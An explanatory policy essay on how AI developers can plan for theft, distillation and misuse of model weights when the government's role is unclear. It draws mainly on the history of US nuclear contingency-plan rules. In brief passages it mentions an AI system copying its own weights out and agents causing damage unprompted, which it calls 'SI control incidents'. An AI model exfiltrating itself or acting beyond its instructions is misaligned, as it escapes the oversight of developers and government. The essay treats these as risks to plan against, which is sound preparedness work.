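# Response plans for theft and misuse of AI models when the government's response is undefined

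## What a response plan is and how the government's part can be undefined

A response plan, or contingency plan, sets out in writing the decisions and actions an organization will take when a specified event occurs, and names the person or body responsible for each. Companies that hold something dangerous write such plans for its theft or misuse. But part of the response belongs to the government, and the companies may not know what the government intends to do. Operators of nuclear facilities in the United States had this problem in the late 1970s, and developers of frontier AI models (those at or near the most capable of their time) have it now.

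In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitoring software detects that a server holding the company's newest model has sent a very large amount of data to an unfamiliar outside address over the past two days. The data may be the model itself. Someone has to decide what to shut down and whom to call first: the FBI, a cybersecurity agency, the firm that rents out the servers or the company's own lawyers. Disconnecting the server would stop further copying but alert the intruder, and wiping it would destroy the record of what data left and how.

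The company can settle both of those matters in advance and write down the answers, but it can't settle how the government will respond to its call. An agency might send investigators within the hour, order the company to take the model offline, ask it to stay silent while an operation runs abroad, or note the report and do nothing more.

### Theft, distillation and misuse

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, on why weights are valuable. The researchers say weights combine the results of several expensive inputs (computing power, prepared training data and better algorithms), so a thief can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

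Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data, such as model weights, out of the systems that hold it. An outside hacker or an employee can do it, and in Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, an insider helps a foreign government get in. The AI system itself may also copy the data. In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to pay particular attention to the channels through which an agent could copy model weights.

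Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorized when an outsider does it against the provider's terms. The weights stay on the developer's servers, which send only answers to what look like customers, so an alarm set to catch large outgoing files will not go off.

Misuse is harmful use of a model by someone who has access to it, whether or not that access was authorized. A fraudster with a paid account and a hostile state with a stolen copy are both misusing the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats malicious use as one of three broad categories of risk. It lists scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the documented harms, but reports little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Misuse remains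 a problem even when the weights are well protected, because people with bad intentions will keep testing what they can do with the models that companies offer to the public, as *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) points out.

An agent that does damage without anyone's instruction fits none of these definitions well. The October guidance has its own term for this, "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies treat a system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, and the AI system as the source of a control incident. An incident can be both, for example when an agent breaks into somebody else's network.

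What the developer can still do depends heavily on whether the model was misused, distilled or stolen. It can close the account of a customer who misuses or distills a model, although a distiller keeps the answers already collected. A stolen copy runs on somebody else's machines, where the developer has no account to close and cannot see what the thief asks the model to do.

### Prevention and response

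Prevention covers what a company does to stop anyone from stealing the weights, such as limiting who can reach them, watching for disloyal insiders, and keeping the machines off the open internet. RAND grades this protection on five security levels. Response begins when someone has reason to think prevention has failed.

Nuclear law supplies a definition of a response plan that is exact enough to borrow. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Safeguards Contingency Plans* (1978), a rule printed in the Federal Register, an acceptable plan had to contain:

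- decisions and actions, fixed in advance, that meet stated objectives;
- the data, criteria, procedures and mechanisms that people need in order to carry them out;
- the individual, group or organization responsible for each decision and action.

CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still carries a nearly identical definition in a copy last checked for updates in August 2026.

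In the invented case, one objective would be to find out within a few hours whether the outgoing data contained a complete set of weights. The data for this would be the network logs. The criterion might be a volume of traffic above which the company assumes that a complete set was taken, and the responsible person would be the head of security, with a deputy, both identified by name. The plan also has to specify the initiating event, which is the alarm, loss or threat that starts the response. For misuse of publicly available models, Neilon calls such events "triggers", such as unusual patterns of use or a report from outside. When a trigger occurs, staff turn to a playbook that already sets out their roles and lines of communication.

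Wasil and colleagues argue that a government preparing for the theft of model weights should put most of its effort into prevention, because nobody can retrieve the weights once they have spread. Their paper's scenarios reflect this preference. The one in which a developer loses control of an AI system includes steps for the first 48 hours, while the one about stolen weights has passages on detection and prevention but none on response.

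That argument is strong for the weights but weaker for everything else. After a theft, the developer still has to find out how the thief got in before the thief uses the same route to steal the next model. It also has to warn the people the thief is most likely to attack, and decide whether to keep selling access to a model that an adversary can now study for as long as it likes.

Some of the measures that Wasil and colleagues list under prevention are also responses. They suggest locking down the data center that holds the weights, opening talks with the suspected attacker, and disrupting the attacker's cyber operations before the theft takes place. Each depends on a warning, so each needs an initiating event and somebody with the authority to act. A company can lock down its own data center, but talks with a foreign state and operations against its hackers are a government's job, so a company's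 plan can only allow for them.

### Missing material and copied weights

Nuclear material is physical, so when a thief takes it, the owner no longer has it and an inventory can reveal the loss. The Commission's Federal Register notice gives accounting results that show material "missing or unaccounted for" as one example of an event that could start a response. Recovery also has a definite meaning, because if investigators find the material and the amount matches the loss, the thief no longer has it.

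When a thief copies a model's weights, the developer still has its own file and its customers notice nothing. Because nothing is missing, signs of the theft have to come from network logs, odd behavior by an employee's account, or a tip from somebody who has seen the model running elsewhere. The thief can also easily make more copies. If police seize a server with the weights on it, they recover nothing the developer had lost, and they still don't know whether other copies exist. Wasil and colleagues conclude that a government would by then have few options, and that it might need a major international effort involving every actor that holds the weights.

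Early detection can limit the damage. If the developer catches the transfer while it is still running, the thief may have an incomplete file. If the data went to a commercial hosting company that is willing to help, that company may be able to freeze the storage and check its logs for further downloads. These chances last for hours or perhaps days and depend on reaching the right person, so the lack of a known government contact does the most harm at the start.

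The difference also changes what a plan can aim for. A plan for stolen plutonium can aim to recover it, but a plan for stolen weights needs objectives that the company can reach without getting anything back, such as establishing what the thief has, closing the route, and preparing likely victims. The 1978 rule required criteria for ending a response as well as for beginning one, and recovery is an obvious criterion for ending a response to stolen nuclear material. A theft of weights has no such clear end point, so the company has to choose one, for instance when models of equal ability are freely available and the stolen copy gives its holder no advantage.

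### Three ways a government role can be undefined

A company writing a plan needs to know whom to contact in the government and how soon to expect an answer. It also needs to know what legal powers the government holds, so that it can tell an order from a request, and something about what other bodies are doing, so that its own actions do not interfere with theirs.

**The role may be absent.** In 2024 Wasil and colleagues found no AI-related risk in the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's assessment of the country's readiness for emergencies, and urged the government to clarify which departments would be responsible for what. A developer whose model was stolen that year could still have called the FBI, which investigates computer intrusions, but such a theft requires more than a criminal investigation. Wasil and colleagues were still asking for at least one hotline with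 staff trained to recognize an AI emergency, and for formal plans that said when a response should begin. Without these, a company lacks all four pieces of information, so it should plan to carry out every step itself and not rely on official help.

**The government's role may exist but be unpublished or classified.** For example, a recent executive order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, includes classified benchmarking of AI models, according to the policy database AGORA. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that a secret test will determine which new models count as frontier models, and that the NSA will inform developers of the result "as appropriate". The order concerns new models rather than stolen ones, but a secret plan for theft would put a developer in much the same position. The developer might know whom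 to contact but not the timetable or, most importantly, what others were doing. It could unknowingly shut down a server that intelligence officers were using to watch the thief.

Security clearances for a few employees only partly help with this, because an employee who learns the government's plan in a classified briefing cannot copy it into a document that the night shift will read. The company's plan can at least name the cleared employee and list the steps on which staff must consult that person first.

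**The role may be public but unsettled.** For example, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body, on 4 October 2026. Later that month, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the force was still working out how AI companies should report incidents and how industry and government should respond. Knowing whom to contact is a smaller problem, because the October guidance already names offices at NIST and the NSA that take voluntary reports of control incidents.

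Legal power is harder to determine. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, so a company planning today does not know whether notification will be voluntary or mandatory. It also cannot easily tell who else will be involved. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to keep its investigations from interfering with one another, and according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the effect "remains to be seen". A planner can write interim instructions for a role of this kind, provided they include a review date. The first such date would be the beginning of February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day deadline for recommendations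 falls, though those recommendations will not yet be rules.

### Why nuclear regulation is a useful source

The 1978 rule dealt with the same division of labor. It required private companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run nuclear facilities or hold nuclear material to plan for threats, theft and sabotage. They had to decide in advance who would do what if somebody took material that could harm people far beyond the site. The government kept part of the response to itself, and the Commission accepted that it was responsible for making the companies' plans compatible with federal ones. The companies therefore had to write complete plans for their own part of the response without controlling the government's part. Their method, a table of events, decisions and responsible bodies, does not depend on what has been stolen.

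A nuclear licensee that wanted to operate had to submit most of its response plan for the Commission's approval. If the licensee was unsure about the federal side of the plan, the Commission was responsible for making the two fit. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management by frontier AI companies is still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions have turned parts of it into law. They count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies intend to manage the risks of more capable models.

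## The 1978 nuclear rule on licensees' contingency plans

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed its rule on 19 May 1977 and published the final version on 23 March 1978. In between, several commenters objected to a sentence that seemed to make licensees responsible for compatibility with the federal response, and the NRC deleted it.

### The proposal of May 1977

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC, required the agency to develop contingency plans for threats, thefts and sabotage involving licensed nuclear material. Congress also wanted to know whether the government should guard the material itself. According to the NRC's *Security Agency Study*, participants in hearings had questioned whether existing protection was adequate, and some had suggested direct federal involvement in the security forces. The 1978 rule left the first response to the licensees'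 staff.

The NRC explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (1977), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. Its staff were already working on federal plans, which could involve the FBI, the Energy Research and Development Administration (a forerunner of the Department of Energy) and parts of the Defense Department. The NRC still lacked matching plans from licensees. It expected licensees to have the main role in many incidents because they were closest to the material and facilities at risk.

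The federal plans were not finished, however. A licensee who read the proposal learned which agencies might respond, but not which would take charge, how soon they would arrive or what they could order the company to do. The NRC was asking companies to write plans compatible with a government role that was still unsettled.

The rule covered nuclear power plants, some other reactors, and companies that held or shipped what the NRC called strategic quantities of nuclear material. For a fixed site, the threshold was 5,000 grams on a weighted count:

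grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Five kilograms of uranium-235 was enough to reach the threshold, as was two kilograms of plutonium. The uranium-235 counted only if it was in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent.

Nuclear plants already had emergency plans for accidents and releases of radiation, and the NRC kept the new contingency plans separate. If saboteurs damaged a reactor, the contingency plan would govern the response to the saboteurs. One of its steps would be to start the emergency plan, which dealt with the danger to public health.

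### The five parts of Appendix C

Appendix C to the NRC's regulations on physical protection sets out what a plan must contain. The Federal Register printed the final text in March 1978. The current version on FindLaw, a legal reference website, dates from January 2025 and has the same five parts: Background, Generic Planning Base, Licensee Planning Base, Responsibility Matrix and Procedures.

In the Background, a licensee describes the danger it faces, the plan's purpose and the types of incident it covers, and defines its terms. Several commenters objected to describing the danger themselves. They thought this was the NRC's job, and that theorizing about further threats would take resources away from their existing plans. In response, the NRC let licensees copy a statement from its existing security rule for power reactors. In a March 1979 paper, NRC staff called that statement a "design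 basis threat", meaning the regulator's description of the attacker a licensee must be able to defend against. Felton (1982), the NRC's records director, released the paper under the Freedom of Information Act.

There was a good reason to give every licensee the same description. Two weeks before the proposal came out, GAO, Congress's audit agency, had reported that protection varied from one nuclear power plant to another and that some guard forces had major shortcomings. *Nuclear Powerplant Security* (1977) attributed the differences largely to the NRC's past failure to define minimum threat levels. Besides copying the description, the NRC still wanted each licensee to examine its own site for weaknesses that such an attacker could use, partly because this might suggest more events to plan for.

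The Generic Planning Base is a list of those events, with an objective for each. Licensees had to describe an event as their employees would first perceive it. An employee may notice an alarm or receive a threatening telephone call without knowing for some time whether a theft is under way, so the plan has to start from the alarm or the call. Under Appendix C, a licensee's first objective can be just to find out how serious the situation is, or to get people ready, before it tries to stop the attack or limit the harm.

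The Licensee Planning Base contains the facts about the site: the chain of command, the alarms and weapons, the roads the police would take and the places where they would gather. It also covers legal and company limits on the response, such as the rules on deadly force and on calling in off-duty employees. Some commenters complained that this duplicated their security plans. The NRC let licensees refer to those plans, or combine everything in one document, as long as they covered every item in Appendix C.

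The Responsibility Matrix is the plan's table of events, decisions and responsible bodies. The NRC first proposed a grid with a detailed task description in every cell. The final rule requires a simpler tabulation of responsibilities for each "response entity". Licensees must also assign duties that do not conflict. If the same guard has to block an exit and meet the police at the gate, the plan will fail when both are needed at the same time.

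The following table applies Appendix C to an alarm from a material access area, a space inside a plant that contains nuclear material. The alarm sounds at night, when nobody should be inside. The objective is to find out whether anyone has entered and to stop any material from leaving the site. In a full matrix, this event would be one row with a column for each body, but the table lists the entries vertically to make them easier to read. The entries are invented, since Appendix C prescribes the structure and leaves the content to the licensee.

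| Response entity | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm station operator | Does the alarm match an authorized entry? | Checks the cameras and the entry log, then calls the shift supervisor |
| Security shift supervisor | Is this an intrusion, and should the police come? | Sends guards and closes the site's exits |
| Guards | Do state law and company policy permit force? | Surround the area and search it |
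| Material accounting staff | Does the count agree with the records? | Count the containers in the area |
| Plant manager | Can the response end? | Informs the NRC |
| Local police | How many officers should go, by the department's own criteria? | Block the roads around the site |
| FBI and other federal agencies | Not known to the licensee | Not known to the licensee |

Appendix C also treats signs that a situation is worsening as events. If the accounting staff find a container missing, that discovery would have its own row, with a different objective and probably an earlier call to the police.

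It is unclear whether the federal entry belongs in the table. Appendix C does not restrict the term "response entity" to the licensee's own staff, so a federal agency could appear in the matrix. But local law enforcement agencies were the only outside responders that a licensee had to describe elsewhere in the plan.

The Procedures organize the information in the matrix by person instead of by event, so a guard can read his own duties without studying everyone else's. In its guide for fuel-cycle facilities, which make or process nuclear fuel, the NRC described the summaries of these procedures as simplified presentations of the assigned responsibilities, for use in training and in carrying out the plan.

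### Approval, deadlines and the yearly review

Under the proposal, a licensee would have had to submit all five parts of its contingency plan to the NRC for approval. Several commenters said that this would leave them no flexibility in day-to-day operations. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that the proposal already allowed changes that did not make a plan less effective, but the agency still took the Procedures out of the approval process. Licensees would keep them at the site, and NRC inspectors would check that they agreed with the approved matrix. A licensee could therefore change a telephone number or a guard post without NRC approval, but had to apply for an amendment if the change altered who was responsible for what.

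Licensees could also change the four approved parts without prior approval, unless the change reduced the plan's effectiveness. They had to report each such change within two months and keep a record of it for two years.

The NRC had proposed allowing 120 days for submitting plans. The final rule gave fuel-cycle facilities and shippers of nuclear material until 19 September 1978, 180 days after publication, and nuclear power plants until 23 March 1979. A power plant's plan took effect 30 days after approval. A shipper's plan took effect 30 days after approval or 300 days after publication, whichever was later. The equivalent clause for fuel-cycle facilities reads "300 days after January 17, 1979", which looks like a drafting error, because 17 January 1979 was already the 300th day after publication. Read literally, the clause would have kept those plans from taking effect until at least November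 1979.

Before a plan took effect, the licensee had to have all the equipment it named in working order, detailed procedures available at the site, and trained staff. After that, the licensee had to arrange a review at least every 12 months by people who neither managed the security program nor had direct responsibility for carrying it out. The reviewers examined the contingency procedures and how staff followed them, the testing and maintenance of the security system, and the local police's commitments. They reported their findings to the management of both the plant and the company, and the plant kept the findings available for inspection for two years.

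### Who had to make the plans compatible

The NRC had mentioned compatibility twice in the Federal Register of May 1977, giving different impressions of who was responsible for it. In its explanation of the proposal, the NRC wrote that it "must ensure" that each important licensee had a plan compatible with the federal ones, which suggests that the duty was the NRC's. But in the introduction to Appendix C, which would become part of the regulations, it wrote that the licensees' responses should be "compatible with Federal responses". A company reading the appendix could reasonably conclude that it would be blamed for a mismatch.

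Several commenters objected that the NRC was better placed to coordinate the responses. The NRC answered in the final notice that it had never meant to make licensees responsible for compatibility, and that it was deleting the statement because people had misinterpreted it. That explanation describes the appendix generously.

The NRC said it would instead achieve the goal through three guides it was issuing, each called "Standard Format and Content", for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and transportation. It would ensure that the guides provided for compatibility, so that a licensee who followed the right one would have a plan that fitted the federal plans. In principle, this can work even if the licensee never sees the federal plans, because someone who knows them writes the template. By filling it in, the licensee produces a plan to call the right agency at the right time and report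 what that agency needs.

There are reasons to doubt that it worked so well in practice. A template can only reflect federal plans that exist. The NRC was still developing those plans in May 1977, and it did not announce in the final notice that it had finished them. The NRC also wrote that it had prepared the guide for fuel-cycle facilities to help make plans complete and to simplify its own review, and it did not mention federal plans in that statement of purpose. The guide did include a complete example plan, which would have helped a licensee with the layout.

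The NRC also issued the guides for public comment at the same time as the final rule, so licensees had to write their plans from a text that the NRC might still revise. Commenters raised a similar problem with a companion set of security rules, first proposed in July 1977, saying they could not fully judge the rules without seeing the guidance. In the paper that Felton released, NRC staff recommended that those rules take effect 120 days after publication, to leave time to collect comments and finish the guidance. Licensees writing contingency plans got no assurance that their guidance would be finished first. In a list archived in 2009, the NRC still marked the March 1978 guides for power plants and fuel-cycle facilities "for Comment".

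The NRC revised the power-plant guide in June 2009 and now withholds it from the public as Safeguards Information. It withdrew the transportation guide in April 2020. The fuel-cycle guide still has its March 1978 text, and the NRC identified no issues when it reviewed the guide in 2020.

Approval was probably a stronger safeguard than the guides. The NRC received each licensee's matrix before the plan took effect, and it was the only party able to see both the matrix and the federal plans. A reviewer who knew the federal plans could have spotted a conflict and sent the matrix back. However, the NRC did not say in the final notice that its reviewers would check for conflicts, and they could not have checked against any part of the federal plans that was still unwritten.

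### What the final text still asked of licensees

The NRC deleted the word "compatible" from Appendix C but left a very similar goal a few lines above it. In the proposal, one of the four goals of a licensee's plan was "to integrate" its response with those of "other entities". In the final version in the Federal Register, the goal is "to ensure the integration" of those responses. The NRC thus made the goal sound slightly more demanding in the same notice in which it told licensees that they were not responsible for ensuring compatibility. It gave no reason for the new wording. "Other entities" is broad enough to include the FBI, and the goal is still in the text on FindLaw.

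The detailed requirements were much narrower than the goal. A licensee had to list the local law enforcement agencies, describe what they could do and when they would respond, and discuss its arrangements for communicating with them. A separate regulation for certain sites required documented liaison with "law enforcement authorities", without saying whether these were local or federal. Nothing in Appendix C required a licensee to name a federal agency, describe what it would do, or explain how command would pass to it. A licensee could therefore meet every specific requirement without knowing what would happen when federal officers arrived. The FBI and the NRC addressed some of these gaps in later arrangements.

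The NRC did not explain this gap, but it is consistent with how the agency treated drills. The agency had proposed that licensees hold periodic drills or tests to make sure responses followed the plan, with no exception for outside forces. In the final notice, it recognized that it was inappropriate to hold licensees responsible for people they did not control, and it relieved them of testing how outside forces would react. A company can ask a police department how many officers it would send, but it cannot order the department to send them to test how long they take.

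The change was fair to the licensees, but it left part of the response untested. The amended regulations do not contain the word "drill". They require a yearly test of the safeguards system "along with" the commitments of the local police, which could mean testing those commitments or only checking that they were still in place. The current general text on FindLaw requires an audit of the commitments, which is clearer and less demanding. The review does not cover commitments by federal agencies. The NRC did not say in the notice who, if anyone, would test the federal response together with a licensee's plan.

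### Federal plans that licensees could not see

The final notice does not mention a classified federal plan. The secrecy provisions in the proposal concerned the licensees' own documents. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register that parts of fuel-cycle licensees' plans would be classified under National Security Decision Memorandum 347, a presidential directive. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know could read those parts, so a company could have had employees who were not allowed to read all of its plan. The NRC left the passage on classification out of the final notice.

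Secrecy also came up at a meeting in Washington on 22 February 1978, a month before the final rule. The minutes of the *Working Group on Safeguards and Security* (1978), part of the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, list representatives of more than a dozen utilities as present. The participants discussed bomb threats, high turnover among guards and the danger of sabotage by an insider. An NRC official told them that the essentially open licensing process conflicted with the need to protect security information, and that the staff were proposing legislation to let the NRC withhold some of it. Here too the concern was to keep the plants' secrets from the public. The minutes record no discussion of federal response plans or of how licensees' plans would fit them.

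Licensees' letters about the proposal would be better evidence. The NRC made copies available in its public document room in Washington, but its final notice only summarized them, without naming the writers. No letter in which a licensee complains about a federal plan it could not see has come to light, although a thorough search of the NRC's archives might still produce one. The closest recorded comment is that the NRC was in a better position to coordinate the responses. The NRC summarized this argument in one sentence, so the commenters may have meant that only the NRC knew what the federal agencies were planning, or they may simply have wanted to avoid the work and the blame.

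## How nuclear licensees were later connected to federal response plans

In the two decades after the 1978 rule, the NRC and the FBI gave licensees much of the information they had lacked about the federal response. The two agencies first agreed on each agency's role, and the FBI later told its field offices to write a plan for each nuclear site.

### The agreement between the NRC and the FBI

The agencies made their agreement in 1979, the year after the final rule. According to the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2000), a notice in the Federal Register, they revised it in 1991 to reflect new legal powers and operating experience. They reviewed it again in 1999, decided it needed no changes, and published the 1991 text in May 2000.

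The memorandum between the NRC and the FBI covers theft of licensed nuclear material, sabotage, attacks on licensed facilities, and credible threats of any of these. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Memorandum of Understanding with the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Travers, 1999), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, includes the full text as an attachment. Whichever agency first hears of an incident must immediately tell the other, so a licensee's report to the NRC alone should also reach the FBI.

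The FBI investigates, coordinates the federal response and advises the NRC on how credible a threat is. The Special Agent in Charge, who heads the responding FBI field office, commands field operations. The NRC manages the public health side of the response and gives the FBI scientific and technical help. The FBI relies on the NRC's judgment about radiation.

The FBI develops contingency plans with local police departments, while the NRC supports joint planning between those departments and the licensees. A police chief near a nuclear plant could therefore be involved in two sets of plans. The memorandum directs the agencies to keep in touch about planning but doesn't make either responsible for reconciling the two sets.

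The memorandum fills in part of the federal row that a licensee in 1978 would have had to leave blank in its responsibility matrix. If an alarm sounded at night and the accounting staff then found a container of nuclear material missing, the federal entries would look roughly like this:

| Response entity | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Special Agent in Charge | What does the scene require, and is a bomb disposal team needed? | Takes command in the field and works with police and the military |
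| NRC headquarters team | How dangerous is the missing material to the public? | Informs the FBI, directs NRC staff, and tries to verify the loss with the Energy or Defense Department |
| NRC staff at the site | Does the NRC need to send more help? | Advise the FBI and report to headquarters |
| FBI and NRC together | What should the press be told? | Coordinate their press releases |

The licensee still would not know how soon the agents would arrive, or whether the Special Agent in Charge could give orders to the plant's own guards. The memorandum is an agreement between two agencies. No licensee signed it, and either agency can end it with 120 days' notice.

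A licensee also could not assume that the government would tell it about every threat. The NRC passes the FBI's warnings about specific threats to the affected licensees, but only with the FBI's approval. The FBI might have good reason to withhold a warning, for instance while it was watching a suspect who would notice extra guards. The FBI also tells the NRC about serious allegations against employees in critical positions at a plant, but the memorandum does not require the NRC to tell the employer.

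The 1999 review showed that the memorandum left some details to other documents. NRC staff checked whether the memorandum still worked after the agency stopped funding a team of experts that assessed nuclear threats. Travers reported that staff made ten comments, none of which led to a change. In one comment, staff asked that the memorandum specify who would notify the Department of Energy and request its help. The reply was that other interagency plans already covered this, and that naming one supporting agency would probably mean naming them all. Other comments concerned states that regulate some nuclear materials under agreements with the NRC. The reply left that subject to a more detailed "Concept of Operations Plan", which NRC staff were still writing in October 1999.

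### The FBI's plans for individual sites

On 21 December 1998, FBI headquarters sent its field offices guidance on writing "Nuclear Site Contingency Plans". The NRC told licensees about the program the following May in *Information Notice No. 99-16* (1999). The program covered about 96 sites, including military, Energy Department and NRC-licensed sites, and 44 of the FBI's 56 field offices had at least one nuclear facility in their area.

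Each FBI field office had to write a plan tailored to each facility. It had to consider the site's existing response plans, coordinate and integrate its plan with the site's security staff, and identify the state and local responders who would take part. In 1978 the NRC had expected to make the plans compatible through its guides for licensees. Twenty years later, the FBI was sending its own staff to the sites to fit the federal plan to the local one.

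The program also gave licensees a named contact. The FBI made the weapons of mass destruction coordinator in each field office responsible for the nuclear plans. The FBI intended to share the finished plans with site security staff, local police and other first responders, and then test them through joint training and exercises.

A licensee might have worried that an FBI agent who came to discuss the plan would also report security weaknesses. According to the NRC, FBI headquarters stressed that the program was for planning and was not an audit or review of the licensee's security. This assurance probably mattered, because an agent can't write a realistic plan for a site if its managers hide its weaknesses.

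The notice did not require licensees to do anything, but the NRC wrote that it supported the program and expected licensees to work with the FBI on the contingency planning described in Appendix C. Even if a licensee did not cooperate, its own plan still had the goal of integrating its response with those of other entities.

The notice left open how the FBI and the NRC would coordinate in an attack that released radiation. The FBI would lead the law enforcement response, while the NRC would act as "Lead Federal Agency" in helping the licensee and local officials with the radiological side. The FBI's site plans had to fit both roles. The NRC said that future notices would provide more detail. A licensee in 1999 knew more about the federal response than earlier licensees had, but it did not have a published rule for whose instructions came first if guards were still searching for an attacker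 while engineers needed to reach a damaged pump.

### Where the licensee's duty ends

The power-plant section of the NRC's *Appendix C to Part 73* describes a contingency plan as the way staff defend a facility against threats "up to and including the design basis threat", so a licensee does not have to be able to defeat every possible attacker. The NRC has two design basis threats, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for the theft or diversion of nuclear material. It raised the requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and issued a revised design basis threat by order in April 2003.

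The details of the security changes that followed were Safeguards Information, which is sensitive but unclassified information that the NRC protects by law. Licensees and their security staff could read them, but people living near a plant could not. The NRC (2026) mentions in its proposal to change the security regulations that the design basis threat focuses on attackers who do not work for a state.

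An older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, sets another limit. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted it in 1967. The regulation exempts an applicant for a reactor license from providing measures specifically to protect the facility against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person".

These limits differ because the design basis threat depends on what the attackers can do, including their numbers, weapons and training, while section 50.13 depends on who they are. The guards might easily be able to stop a small team sent by a foreign government but not a large criminal gang. They also can't tell at the fence who sent the attackers. In practice, the licensee has to prepare its staff for an attack of a certain strength and leave the FBI to determine who was behind it.

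Critics of the NRC have objected that nobody was clearly assigned to defeat an attack stronger than the design basis threat. The licensee is not required to be able to defeat one. The FBI coordinates the federal response, but its memorandum with the NRC does not require a force to be stationed near any plant or to arrive within a given time. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, it replied that there is a limit to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against, and that federal agencies, including the military, are responsible for threats beyond it. This answers the question of who is legally responsible, but a shift supervisor also needs to know which unit will come and how long the guards have to hold out.

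Guards on the ground cannot stop an attack from the air, and the NRC did not expect plants to. The NRC's *Integrated Comment Responses Supporting Final Rule* (2008), which answers comments on a new security rule for power plants, describes what a plant should do when it receives a warning. Licensees would analyze in advance how to protect the people on site, given different amounts of warning and different numbers of staff present. For example, they would work out whether ten minutes was enough time to evacuate. They would turn the results into a decision-making tool for the operators on shift and practice with it in drills.

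The draft rule also required plants to maintain continuous communication with "applicable entities" during such a warning. Commenters worried that this would keep staff on the telephone when they had more urgent work, and one suggested periodic updates instead. The NRC kept the word "continuous" but narrowed the requirement to "threat notification sources". Its examples were the Federal Aviation Administration, the military command that watches North American airspace, law enforcement, and the NRC's own operations center. Licensees then knew whom they had to stay in contact with, though they had no part in deciding whether the military would intercept the aircraft.

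### The power-plant rule of 2009

After September 2001, the NRC imposed most of its new security requirements by order, without the usual public comment. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the final version of the new rule, lists four such orders issued between February 2002 and April 2003. Nuclear power plants revised their contingency plans in response, and the NRC finished approving the revised plans on 29 October 2004.

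The orders covered "integrated response", among other subjects. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2006), the proposed rule, described the results only in general terms because the specifics were Safeguards Information. The results included better coordination with law enforcement and military authorities and improved communication equipment. The proposed rule also required power plants to notify the NRC within 15 minutes of an attack or imminent threat, and within four hours of certain suspicious activities. With the 15-minute deadline and the NRC–FBI memorandum together, both agencies would learn of an attack soon after it began.

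The proposal split Appendix C in two, keeping the existing text for fuel-cycle facilities and other licensees and adding a new section for power plants. As of August 2026, the power-plant section connects a plant's plan with outside forces more than the 1978 text did. The plant must have a command and control structure that includes the response by outside law enforcement agencies, so that decisions reach everyone in time. The plan must also list the available law enforcement agencies and describe what they can do. This list is no longer limited to local agencies, so it can include an FBI field office.

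The new section repeats the 1978 goal of integration, but with a slip in the wording. The general text calls for integration of the licensee's response "with the responses by other entities", while the power-plant text calls for integration of the licensee's response "by other entities". Taken literally, the power-plant wording would make outsiders responsible for the integration, but the NRC probably just dropped a few words.

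The NRC also changed how it reviews the responsibility matrix. In 1978 the matrix was one of four parts that licensees had to submit for approval. A power plant now develops its matrix as site procedures and refers to them in its plan. The same section of the regulations exempts implementing procedures from approval. The NRC therefore seems less likely to see a plant's full matrix before it takes effect, which weakens one of the better opportunities to notice a conflict with federal plans. Inspectors can still examine the procedures and could find a conflict later.

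The NRC received 48 comment letters on the proposal and held three public meetings. Some commenters said the rule would write an inadequate status quo into law. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected instead to the additional requirements, asking why the NRC had not imposed them in 2003 if they were necessary. The NRC answered that it had learned from carrying out the orders, reviewing the plants' plans and watching mock attacks, and that ignoring those lessons would have been a waste. It conceded to another commenter that it had not based the requirements that went beyond the orders on a changing threat, and justified them as safety improvements worth their cost.

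Several commenters wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "unauthorized activities" and "early detection". The NRC said it had tightened the wording as far as it could without revealing Safeguards Information, or had explained its intentions in supporting guidance. Some of that guidance, including the guidance on cybersecurity, was itself Safeguards Information. Licensees with access could use it alongside the public rule, but members of the public who wanted to know whether a plant's plan fitted the government's had only the rule.

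### The proposal of June 2026

On 26 June 2026 the NRC proposed to rewrite many of its security rules, in response to an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens. It estimated that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026) reported that the changes would replace decades-old detailed requirements with a performance-based framework. Comments were due by 27 July, and the changes would take effect only after the NRC issued a final rule.

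In its explanation, the NRC mentions only one change to Appendix C, the removal of fixed intervals for reviewing contingency plans. Power plants would review each part of their security as often as its importance warranted, instead of at least every 24 months. Facilities with the most sensitive nuclear material would still have a fixed interval, which would increase from 12 months to 24.

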